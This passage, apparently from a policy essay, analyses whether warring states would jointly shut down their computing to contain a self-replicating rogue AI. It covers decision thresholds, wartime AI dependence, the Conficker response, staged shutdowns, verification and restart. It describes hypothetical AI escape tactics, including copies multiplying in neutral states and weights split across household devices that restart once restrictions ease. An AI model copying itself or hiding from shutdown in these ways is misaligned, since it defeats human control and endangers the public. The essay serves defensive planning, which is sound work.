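| A removes all its copies; B and C do nothing | 600 | 0.7 days |
| A and B each remove 99%; C does nothing | 208 | 2.3 days |
| A and B remove all their copies; C does nothing | 200 | 2.3 days |
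| A, B and C each remove 99% | 10 | 6.6 days |

If A and B have already removed 99% of their copies, removing the rest gains them less than an hour and a half. Getting C to remove 99% of its copies gains them more than four days. B has twice as many copies as C, so it would be an even worse safe haven. A therefore needs its enemy's help, however thoroughly it cleans its own machines.

The same applies to the countries with most of the world's AI compute. If the AI's copies were spread across countries in the proportions Epoch AI estimated for supercomputers, a perfect shutdown in both the United States and China would leave 10% of the copies elsewhere and delay the AI by 3.3 days.

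If C refused to act, A and B could cut their own links to C. The AI's copies would still multiply in C, but they would find it harder to get back into A and B, which would give engineers there time to repair their machines. A and B would lose whatever services they had in C's data centers, and they would have to stay disconnected until C removed the AI's copies. Iran kept its gateway closed for almost three months, but it had spent years building a domestic network that could run without the rest of the world.

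## Whether a state at war would shut down its own computers

To contain the AI, A and B would have to switch off computers that their armies are using to fight each other. The wars in Iran and Ukraine give a rough idea of how much this would weaken their armies in 2026.

### What the armies would lose

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said they had relied on the Maven Smart System to pick the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The software combines drone video, satellite images and other data on one map and marks possible targets. A thousand strikes in a day was ten times what American forces could have managed without it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer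 from the Washington think tank CSIS. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. If the army switched Maven off, it probably couldn't find 2,000 trained people to take over.

Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April. These totals measure how fast the army works but are weak evidence of what the bombing achieved. Other governments have still drawn conclusions from them. Baptista and Chen report that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited the AI-directed strikes on Iran when he wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

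Ukraine has its own system, Delta. In *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a Ukrainian battalion's chief of staff says his side once needed at least 20 minutes to fire on a newly reported position and now needs three to five. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* reports that Delta runs on servers in foreign countries, out of reach of Russian missiles, and that front-line units connect to it through Starlink. *The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026) counts about 58 data centers in Ukraine and 251 in Russia, which has accepted slower computing in return for control over it. If neutral and allied countries closed their data centers, Ukraine would lose far more than Russia, so a shutdown on equal terms can still favour one side.

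Iran has treated data centers as targets. In early March 2026 its drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, and that an Iranian news agency said Iran deliberately struck the Bahrain data center for this reason. Nobody has said publicly whether the strikes disrupted US military computing. In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline, but that most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups.

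The American bombing continued despite the loss of three buildings. A joint shutdown would be more disruptive, because the AI could run in the spare data centers that Amazon's customers moved to, and those would have to close too. State A would also have reason to distrust any request from State B to switch off a data center that B would like to destroy anyway.

### An army that suddenly lost its connection

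The Russian and Ukrainian armies had both come to depend on Starlink by February 2026, when SpaceX cut off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by Kyiv. It did so at the request of Ukraine's defence minister, and Russian troops in Ukraine lost service while Ukrainian troops kept it. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) dates the cutoff to 1 February, and *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates it to 5 February.

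A Ukrainian drone operator told BBC News that the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front had become 20% to 40% less effective. Some Russian units went back to radio, which made their plans easier for the Ukrainians to follow. Other Ukrainian soldiers noticed little change, or attributed it to the weather and troop rotations. Russian troops kept advancing in several places, and by 9 February Russia was sending large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front, OSW reports. The German foundation still expected Russia to need three to five years to find an adequate replacement.

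Ukrainian activists immediately exploited the confusion by posing as people who could reconnect the Russians' terminals. Soldiers who wrote to them gave away details of 2,425 terminals, and Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of those near the front. If A disconnected alone, B could set similar traps for A's soldiers and engineers, desperate to get back online.

Russia lost only a satellite link, so an army built around AI would probably lose more by switching off its chips. But a planned shutdown would give units time to lay cables and practise with radios.

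### A rule for deciding

A's leaders would have to weigh these losses against a danger that may not be real and an enemy that may not join in. Let $p$ be the chance that the threat is real and $q$ the chance that B also shuts down. $L$ is the loss that A avoids if both do. Shutting down costs A $c_1$ if it acts alone and $c_2$ if B acts too. The second cost should be much smaller, because the balance between two armies changes little when both lose the same tools. If only a joint shutdown works, A should take part when

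$$pqL > (1-q)c_1 + qc_2$$

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side the expected cost. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q > \frac{c_1}{pL + c_1 - c_2}$$

Suppose $L$ is 100, $c_1$ is 30 and $c_2$ is 5. If the threat has a 50% chance of being real, A should shut down if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to join. If the chance is 20%, that threshold rises to 67%. At 5%, the expected benefit of a joint shutdown is 5, the same as $c_2$, so A would gain nothing by shutting down even if B were certain to join.

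In the earlier wartime example, two strong pieces of evidence raised the chance of a rogue AI to 34%. At that level, A needs only about an even chance that B will join to justify shutting down its own computers. Good evidence of a rogue AI can therefore help bring about a joint shutdown as much as trust in the enemy can.

The rule treats $p$ and $q$ as independent, which is too pessimistic if B can see the same damage as A. Suppose the threat is 20% likely to be real, and B is 90% likely to join if it is real and 50% likely if it isn't. B's overall chance of joining is then 58%, below the 67% threshold, but A should still shut down because B is more likely to join if the threat is real, which is when joining matters.

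### When cheating pays

So far A gains nothing by staying connected while B goes dark. In a war it would gain a lot. If 25 of the 30 that a lone shutdown costs is military disadvantage, the enemy presumably gains about 25 from it. Call this gain $g$. A prefers a joint shutdown to cheating if

$$pL - c_2 > g$$

With these numbers, that means $p$ above 30%. Above that level, A and B have a coordination problem that game theorists call a stag hunt. Each wants to shut down if the other does, and holds back only for fear that the other won't. Below 30%, each side does best by keeping its computers on while the other shuts down, even though both might be better off if both shut down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't solve it. A and B would need a way to detect and penalize cheating.

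A's shutdown may also help by itself, for example by stopping the copies that are attacking A's own power grid. Let $u$ be the loss A avoids by acting alone. The table shows how likely B must be to join in each case.

| Chance that the threat is real | Only a joint shutdown helps | A would also gain 25 by cheating | No gain from cheating, and A's shutdown averts 20 by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 31% |
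| 20% | 67% | No chance is high enough | 63% |
| 5% | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

If $pu$ is greater than $c_1$, A should shut down its computers regardless of what B does, provided a joint shutdown is worthwhile too. With a 50% chance of a real threat, $u$ must be above 60, which is plausible if most of the copies are in A. But B's shutdown may also help A, so A may prefer to leave the shutdown to B. If either side's shutdown would reduce A's loss by 20, the threshold at a 20% chance of a real threat is 70%, which is worse than the 63% when neither shutdown helps by itself.

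### What governments have done

Egypt and Iran cut their own networks because they expected to benefit regardless of what other countries did. In terms of the rule, their leaders thought $pu$ was greater than $c_1$. In Iran, the public bore most of the loss, while parts of the state's own networks stayed on. So governments will impose heavy losses on civilians to protect themselves, but it doesn't follow that they would disconnect their own armies.

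In 2020 many governments closed much of their economies to slow COVID-19. Britain hesitated for weeks. Honigsbaum (2021), in *Imagining pandemics now, and then*, writes that British advisers doubted the public would tolerate a lockdown until China had shown that one could work and Italy had ordered its own. A new model then projected 250,000 British deaths even with milder measures, and the government ordered a lockdown on 23 March. By mid-2021 about 152,000 people in Britain had died, a toll Honigsbaum attributes partly to the delay.

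Lockdowns also protected the country that ordered them, even if its neighbours did nothing. A and B would have no example to copy, and an AI quietly gathering compute would give them no sign as visible as full hospitals. Britain's delay also suggests that a government that waits for better evidence may have less left to save. If waiting raises $p$ from 20% to 50%, A has a stronger case for acting only if it can still avoid a loss of more than 40, out of the original 100.

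Leaders at war have refused precautions much less drastic than shutting down their own computers. In 1918, Philadelphia held its war-bond parade and Woodrow Wilson kept the troopships sailing during an influenza pandemic that killed more Americans than the war did, as *Combating an invisible enemy* notes. On one ship full of sick soldiers, officers kept preparing for war despite the risk of infection, and the survivors had to parade in England while still weak, according to a diary published in *Pandemic Influenza Outbreak on a Troop Ship*.

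Arthur Newsholme, the British official who had withheld advice to the public, had another reason besides the war. He told doctors in November 1918 that he knew of no public health measure that could resist pandemic influenza. He thought that precautions would save few lives, which corresponds to a low $L$ in the rule. A's generals could likewise argue that a shutdown would save few lives if copies of the AI kept running in C.

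*Environments, Behaviors, and Inequalities* reports that Philadelphia had to close its schools, churches and theatres within days of the parade anyway. Honigsbaum cites research finding that cities that banned gatherings, such as St Louis, had a lower peak of illness and recovered faster economically. Similarly, a state that refuses to shut down its computers early may still face a later and worse shutdown.

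In September 2022 Ukraine's nuclear company shut down the last working reactor at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian troops were occupying, after shelling had repeatedly cut the plant's power lines. This is one of the few cases of a state at war switching off something valuable to prevent an accident. But the reactor had been powering only the plant itself for several days, so Ukraine gave up little.

### NotPetya

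Some states have also released software that harmed their own companies. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data in more than 60 countries. The White House blamed the Russian military in February 2018, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over this and other attacks, and put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

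According to Raam op Rusland, a Dutch site on Russian affairs, the malware also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz, probably through their Ukrainian affiliates. Fortune (2017) reported that Rosneft's website went down for at least two hours, but the company said its oil production was unaffected.

Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, estimates that NotPetya cost Russia about $245 million, out of $10 billion worldwide. The estimate is very rough. He took the attack's cost to the Western companies Maersk and Merck as a share of their revenue, applied that share to Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, and counted only 20% of the result because neither Russian company had to stop its main business. He admits that the 20% is arbitrary. Even three times the estimate would be less than 0.05% of Russia's GDP, which he considers too little to change Russian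 strategy.

Johansmeyer puts Ukraine's losses at no more than $560 million, so Russia may have lost nearly half as much as the country it was attacking. Four months later another piece of malware, Bad Rabbit, hit Russia harder than Ukraine, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for that too.

B should therefore not expect A to stop an AI just because it is also damaging some of A's companies. But NotPetya is poor evidence about how A would respond to a threat to its survival, because the losses were small and the malware did not keep adapting. It is also unclear whether the Russian officers expected the malware to spread back to Russia.

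### Whether survival would override the war

The argument for expecting a shutdown is that a state can't win a war if it no longer exists. If the AI might destroy both countries, $L$ is far larger than anything either could gain from the war, so even a small probability of a real threat is enough to justify shutting down. If $L$ rises from 100 to 1,000, then at a 5% chance of a real threat, A needs B to be only 40% likely to join. That is the same threshold as for a 50% chance when $L$ is 100.

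Shutting down may also weaken a state's war effort less than its generals fear. A computer that the AI has taken over is of little use to the army and may be dangerous to it. If both armies go back to radios and paper maps, each stays about as strong relative to the other as it was before. Enemies have also made narrow deals during wars, as Israel and Hamas did over polio, a smaller threat than a rogue AI would be.

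Those who doubt this point out that the decision belongs to leaders, who don't always share their country's fate. A leader who expects defeat to bring prison or death has less to lose from a disaster and may be tempted to take desperate risks, which political scientists call "gambling for resurrection." Such a leader might leave the AI running, hoping it will do more harm to the enemy than to their own country, especially if the enemy depends more on computers.

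On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies already across the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and power stations. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and many local officials evaded the order because they expected to live in Germany after the war. So the people who have to carry out a leader's order may be unwilling to gamble with the country, even when the leader is willing.

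The winning side has a different reason to refuse, because a pause gives the enemy time to recover. If a joint shutdown costs the winner 25 instead of 5, and the threat is 50% likely to be real, the winner needs a 55% chance that the loser will join. If the threat is only 20% likely to be real, the shutdown isn't worthwhile for the winner even if the loser is certain to join. The loser may welcome the pause. Suppose its leaders care so little about the future that $L$ is only 20 for them. With the usual costs and a 50% chance of a real threat, they would need to be 86% sure that the enemy will join. If the pause relieved their army, and so gained them 10 instead of costing them 5, they would need to be only 60% sure. The loser might then propose a shutdown mainly to stop an offensive, and the winner would suspect this even when the threat was real.

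I find the doubters more convincing about the first days of an incident, when the evidence is weakest and most leaders would see a possible catastrophe as less urgent than a battle they might lose that week. The argument that states would shut down to survive becomes much stronger once the AI has visibly damaged both armies, but by then there may be too many copies for a shutdown to stop them all. Leaders would probably be most willing to shut down their computers in an evenly matched war, because neither side would be close to winning or losing.

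### Who can give the order

Even leaders who want to shut down their state's computers may not control all of them. American commanders, for example, were using Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, which Palantir supplies. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months.

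That order came just hours before the bombing of Iran began, and the military kept using Claude because it had become too important to remove, The Decoder reported, citing The Washington Post. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and could not easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified networks takes a lot of work. The order's six-month deadline allowed the military to keep using Claude, so doing so did not disobey the president. But the government still used an AI in war that it had publicly said it wanted to be rid of. In an emergency it could cut the AI off in minutes, but it would lose the time the order allowed for replacing it.

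Companies also have their own interests. At least eighteen American technology companies were supporting Ukraine's civilian needs or its war effort by February 2024, according to Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*. They warn that a company whose market value depends on its success in a war may want something different from the government it serves. It might resist a shutdown that would damage its reputation. It might also shut down early to avoid blame for a disaster, and the government might then order it to keep its computers running.

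A state's allies can also control whether its computers stay on. Ukraine's government could order its troops to stop using Delta, but the servers are abroad, and their hosts could turn them off without asking Ukraine or leave them on after Ukraine had promised to shut them down. A supplier to both armies would be more useful, because it could cut both off at the same moment and neither would have to go first. SpaceX has already cut off one army, in February 2026.

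B has to allow for all this when it estimates how likely A is to keep a promise. Suppose a shutdown in A needs the army, two cloud companies and an ally to comply, and each is independently 90% likely to do so. The chance that all four comply is 66%, even if A's president is sincere. If the threat is only 20% likely to be real, 66% is just short of the 67% B needs. If only two parties had to comply, the chance would be 81%.

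## Shutting down together, checking compliance and restarting

Even if everyone in A and B who controls compute is willing to switch it off, they must still act within the same hours and follow a common plan. The fight against the Conficker worm in 2009 shows how hard this is in peacetime. Organisations in more than 100 countries each had to block their share of the domain names the worm might use, and those names changed every day.

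### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch. A second version, in December, also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, recounts what happened, using interviews with 15 of the defenders.

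Every day, each infected computer calculated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions from the worm's author, because defenders could easily have blocked a fixed address. The author could calculate the same list and had to register only one name on it. Researchers worked out the formula, which let them register the names first and point them to "sinkholes", servers that recorded which infected computers connected. The researchers could not use the names to make the worm delete itself, because it accepted only code with the author's digital signature.

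In early February 2009, Microsoft, the FBI, several registries (the organisations that run endings such as .com) and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, met in Atlanta and organised the blocking. Some of the names ended in .cn, so the group also needed China's registry, which has strong ties to the government. They had worried about this, but China agreed soon after a public holiday. According to some analysts, it even took over names that already had owners without checking who they were. However, it kept the data from its own sinkhole, and data sharing between China and the United States caused conflict in the group.

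The worm's author responded with a third version. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under at least 110 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to bring in the new registries. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that some refused to block anything without a court order. ICANN's contact details for others were wrong. Most registries eventually cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every name.

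A small error rate matters more on a longer list. If the group had missed one name in 10,000, it would have missed one every 40 days on the short list and five a day on the long one. Each computer with the third version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so about 1% of them would try any one missed name that day. But an author who registered five missed names every day would reach 78% of the computers within a month.

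In March the group overlooked two or three names, and more computers upgraded to the third version. Nearly a million eventually did. The third version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, which blocking names couldn't prevent. About a week after 1 April, the author used this route to install fake antivirus software.

Most members still considered the blocking a success, because the author never regained control of the millions of computers that had the first two versions. They called the effort to clean those computers a failure, and a year after the worm appeared, it was still on between 5 and 13 million of them. The registries had agreed to keep blocking names until the end of 2009, and some then said they would stop blocking the third version's names.

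China gave up almost nothing by blocking a few domain names in peacetime, while B would be switching off computers its army uses. The worm also couldn't adapt by itself. Its author released five versions in less than five months, so defenders had weeks to study most of them. A rogue AI might change its methods within hours, and its copies would keep running without instructions from anyone.

The group's informality would be hard to copy in a war. Many of its core members already knew each other, and several thought cooperation with other countries would have been politicised if the US government had led it. Engineers in A and B would need their governments' permission to talk to each other. Registries and network companies in neutral countries might therefore be better placed to send out the lists.

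### Response plans that leave out the enemy

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures against an AI into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt:

| Class | Against a rogue AI | Against an accident involving many automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, human approval for certain steps |
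| 1 | Cutting or dividing networks, denying it compute, "coordinated international response" | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between them |

A government should move up a class only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the stronger measures would. A and B could easily disagree about when that point has been reached. If the AI has crippled B's power grid but only stolen some compute in A, B would be ready for Class 1 while A was still in Class 0. They would do better to agree on a trigger that both can measure, such as the number of infected data centers.

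The measures against accidents work like the circuit breakers that halt stock trading in a crash. They are automatic, so they might appeal to enemies who don't trust each other to act. But one side could trip the other's breaker, for instance by faking the signs of an accident just before an offensive. Gruetzemacher does not say how countries would coordinate and lists this as a limitation of the framework.

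China's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) suggests measures for each phase. For example, companies that supply compute would watch for signs that an AI is copying itself and could cut off its access to hardware. These measures are proposals, not Chinese rules, and none involves acting with another state.

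China has shown that it can act quickly at home. In early 2026, its regulators restricted the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies soon after it became popular, because they were worried about data security.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what A and B would need. It recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, as American negotiators did with limits on certain refrigerants years before governments adopted them in 2016. Its proposed international response teams would include only allies, but it also suggests that countries such as Switzerland, Qatar and Singapore could offer neutral venues and shared laboratories. A and B could each follow their own plan at home if they had a short joint text that specified when a data center counts as off, who goes first and how the shutdown ends.

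### Switching off in turns

Suppose A and B each divide their compute into ten equal portions. A switches off one portion, and B checks that it is off. B then switches off one of its own, A checks, and they continue in turn. Neither is ever more than one portion ahead, so a side that stops partway gains at most a tenth of its compute.

This takes 20 steps with 19 checks between them. If each check takes six hours, the shutdown lasts almost five days. A and B can nearly halve that time, without taking more risk, by cutting the number of checks to ten. After B sees A's first portion go off, B switches off two portions, which puts it one ahead. A then switches off two, for a total of three, and so on.

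In a simultaneous shutdown, both sides switch off everything at an agreed minute. The shutdown is over at once, but if B cheats, A has no compute until it finds out and restarts. A mixed plan would begin with the computers that the armies need least. The table assumes that each check takes six hours and that copies of the AI elsewhere, in C or on small machines, double every day.

| Method | Time spent on checks | Most that a cheat could gain | Growth of copies elsewhere |
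|---|---|---|---|
| One portion at a time | 4.75 days | One tenth | 27-fold |
| Two portions at a time | 2.5 days | One tenth | Nearly 6-fold |
| Seven portions together, then three in turns | 1 day | Seven tenths, mostly civilian | 2-fold |
| Everything together | None | Everything | Almost none |

If the AI's copies double in number every hour, those elsewhere will multiply 64-fold during a single six-hour check, so only a simultaneous shutdown makes sense. If they double every day, the mixed plan looks best, because its staged part protects the computers that matter most in the war.

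Taking turns would also let the AI see the first portions shut down and move its copies to the rest, so A and B should cut the links between portions before they start. The portions are also hard to make equal, and A might save the ones with its best military computers for last. To guard against this, A and B could use the rule for sharing a cake, in which one child cuts and the other chooses. A would divide its compute into ten portions, and B would choose which one A switches off next.

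The last portion is the most dangerous to switch off, because whichever side goes first has none left while its enemy still has one. Early on, going first only leaves a side with nine portions against ten. A and B could switch off their last portions at the same moment, or make those portions much smaller than the others.

### What each side can see from outside

A large data center is hard to hide while it is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and aerial photographs, including infrared images, among the ways to find one. Infrared images could also show B that the cooling equipment at a known site in A had gone cold. If B can measure the site's electricity supply, it can confirm the shutdown, although the site may still be running on backup generators. Internet traffic is weaker evidence, because a disconnected data center looks much the same from abroad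 whether its chips are busy or idle.

None of this would reveal computers that B doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think secret data centers may be hard to detect and recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead. They also doubt that power use alone can show what chips are doing if a state tries to hide it. A and B have an easier task, since they only need to know whether the chips are on. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. A neutral inspector with a power meter in each building could probably finish a check well within six hours.

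B can therefore tell fairly reliably whether A has given up most of its known compute, which is what B needs to know to protect itself in the war. But B can't tell from outside whether the AI is gone, because a machine with eight AI chips may be enough to run a copy, and it uses only about 10 kilowatts, or 0.01% of what a 100-megawatt data center uses.

### Declaring the danger over

Gruetzemacher would keep the restrictions in place until the AI is gone, but a hidden copy may stay dormant until governments lift them. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that governments are relaxing the restrictions, the program reassembles the AI and restarts it.

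Inspecting a sample of machines cannot rule this out. Suppose inspectors check 3,000 machines, chosen at random from a million, and find no trace of the AI. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is infected, but that still allows for nearly 1,000 infected machines. If only one machine were infected, they would have to check 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Even that assumes they would recognise a dormant copy.

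Replacing all the equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it after anything short of an almost existential disaster. A and B would have to restart with some doubt left, and in an order that limits the damage if they are wrong:

1. Restore power while the networks stay off. Machines start in what Gruetzemacher calls a "safe mode", which is for running checks.
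2. Erase the disks, reinstall the software from copies made before the escape, and replace every password and key the AI could have stolen.
3. Reconnect hospitals, water, the power grid and payments, using ordinary processors where possible.
4. Reconnect other domestic networks, one region at a time.
5. Switch the AI chips back on in matching portions, so that neither army gets far ahead.
6. Reopen the links between A, B and C.

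The second step is easy to get wrong. Some people saved their files to a USB stick before they cleaned the Conficker worm off their computers, then reinfected them by plugging the stick back in. Companies reinfected whole networks this way.

Each step of the restart also needs a waiting period. If defenders reliably notice the AI only once it has about 1,000 copies, a single survivor that doubles every day would go unnoticed for ten days. If the AI chips were restarted in ten portions, with a ten-day wait after each, the process would take more than three months, and both armies would press for shorter waits. A copy that stays dormant could outlast any fixed period. Engineers might get it to reveal itself by connecting suspect machines to a closed network and feeding them false news that the emergency was over.

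Neither A nor B should decide alone when the danger is over, since the side losing the war may want to prolong the pause. They could require both governments and a neutral technical team to agree before each step. A government that objected would have 48 hours to show the team its evidence, and the team would then decide.

If the all-clear was wrong, the signs would include new break-ins on decoy computers, chips running work that nobody ordered, or someone using an old password that engineers had replaced. Sinkholes, which redirect malware's traffic to servers that defenders control, would help if the AI's tools still contacted known addresses, as the Conficker worm did, because each contact reveals an infected machine. If any of these signs appear, engineers should disconnect the portion they restored last and leave the earlier ones running unless they find traces of the AI there too.

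If one of A's sites restarted early, B would see heat or rising power use there. That could mean A was cheating or the AI had restarted the machines. B should ask A over the incident channel to switch the site off within an hour and let the neutral team in. If A refused, B could restart one portion of its own machines and keep the rest off.
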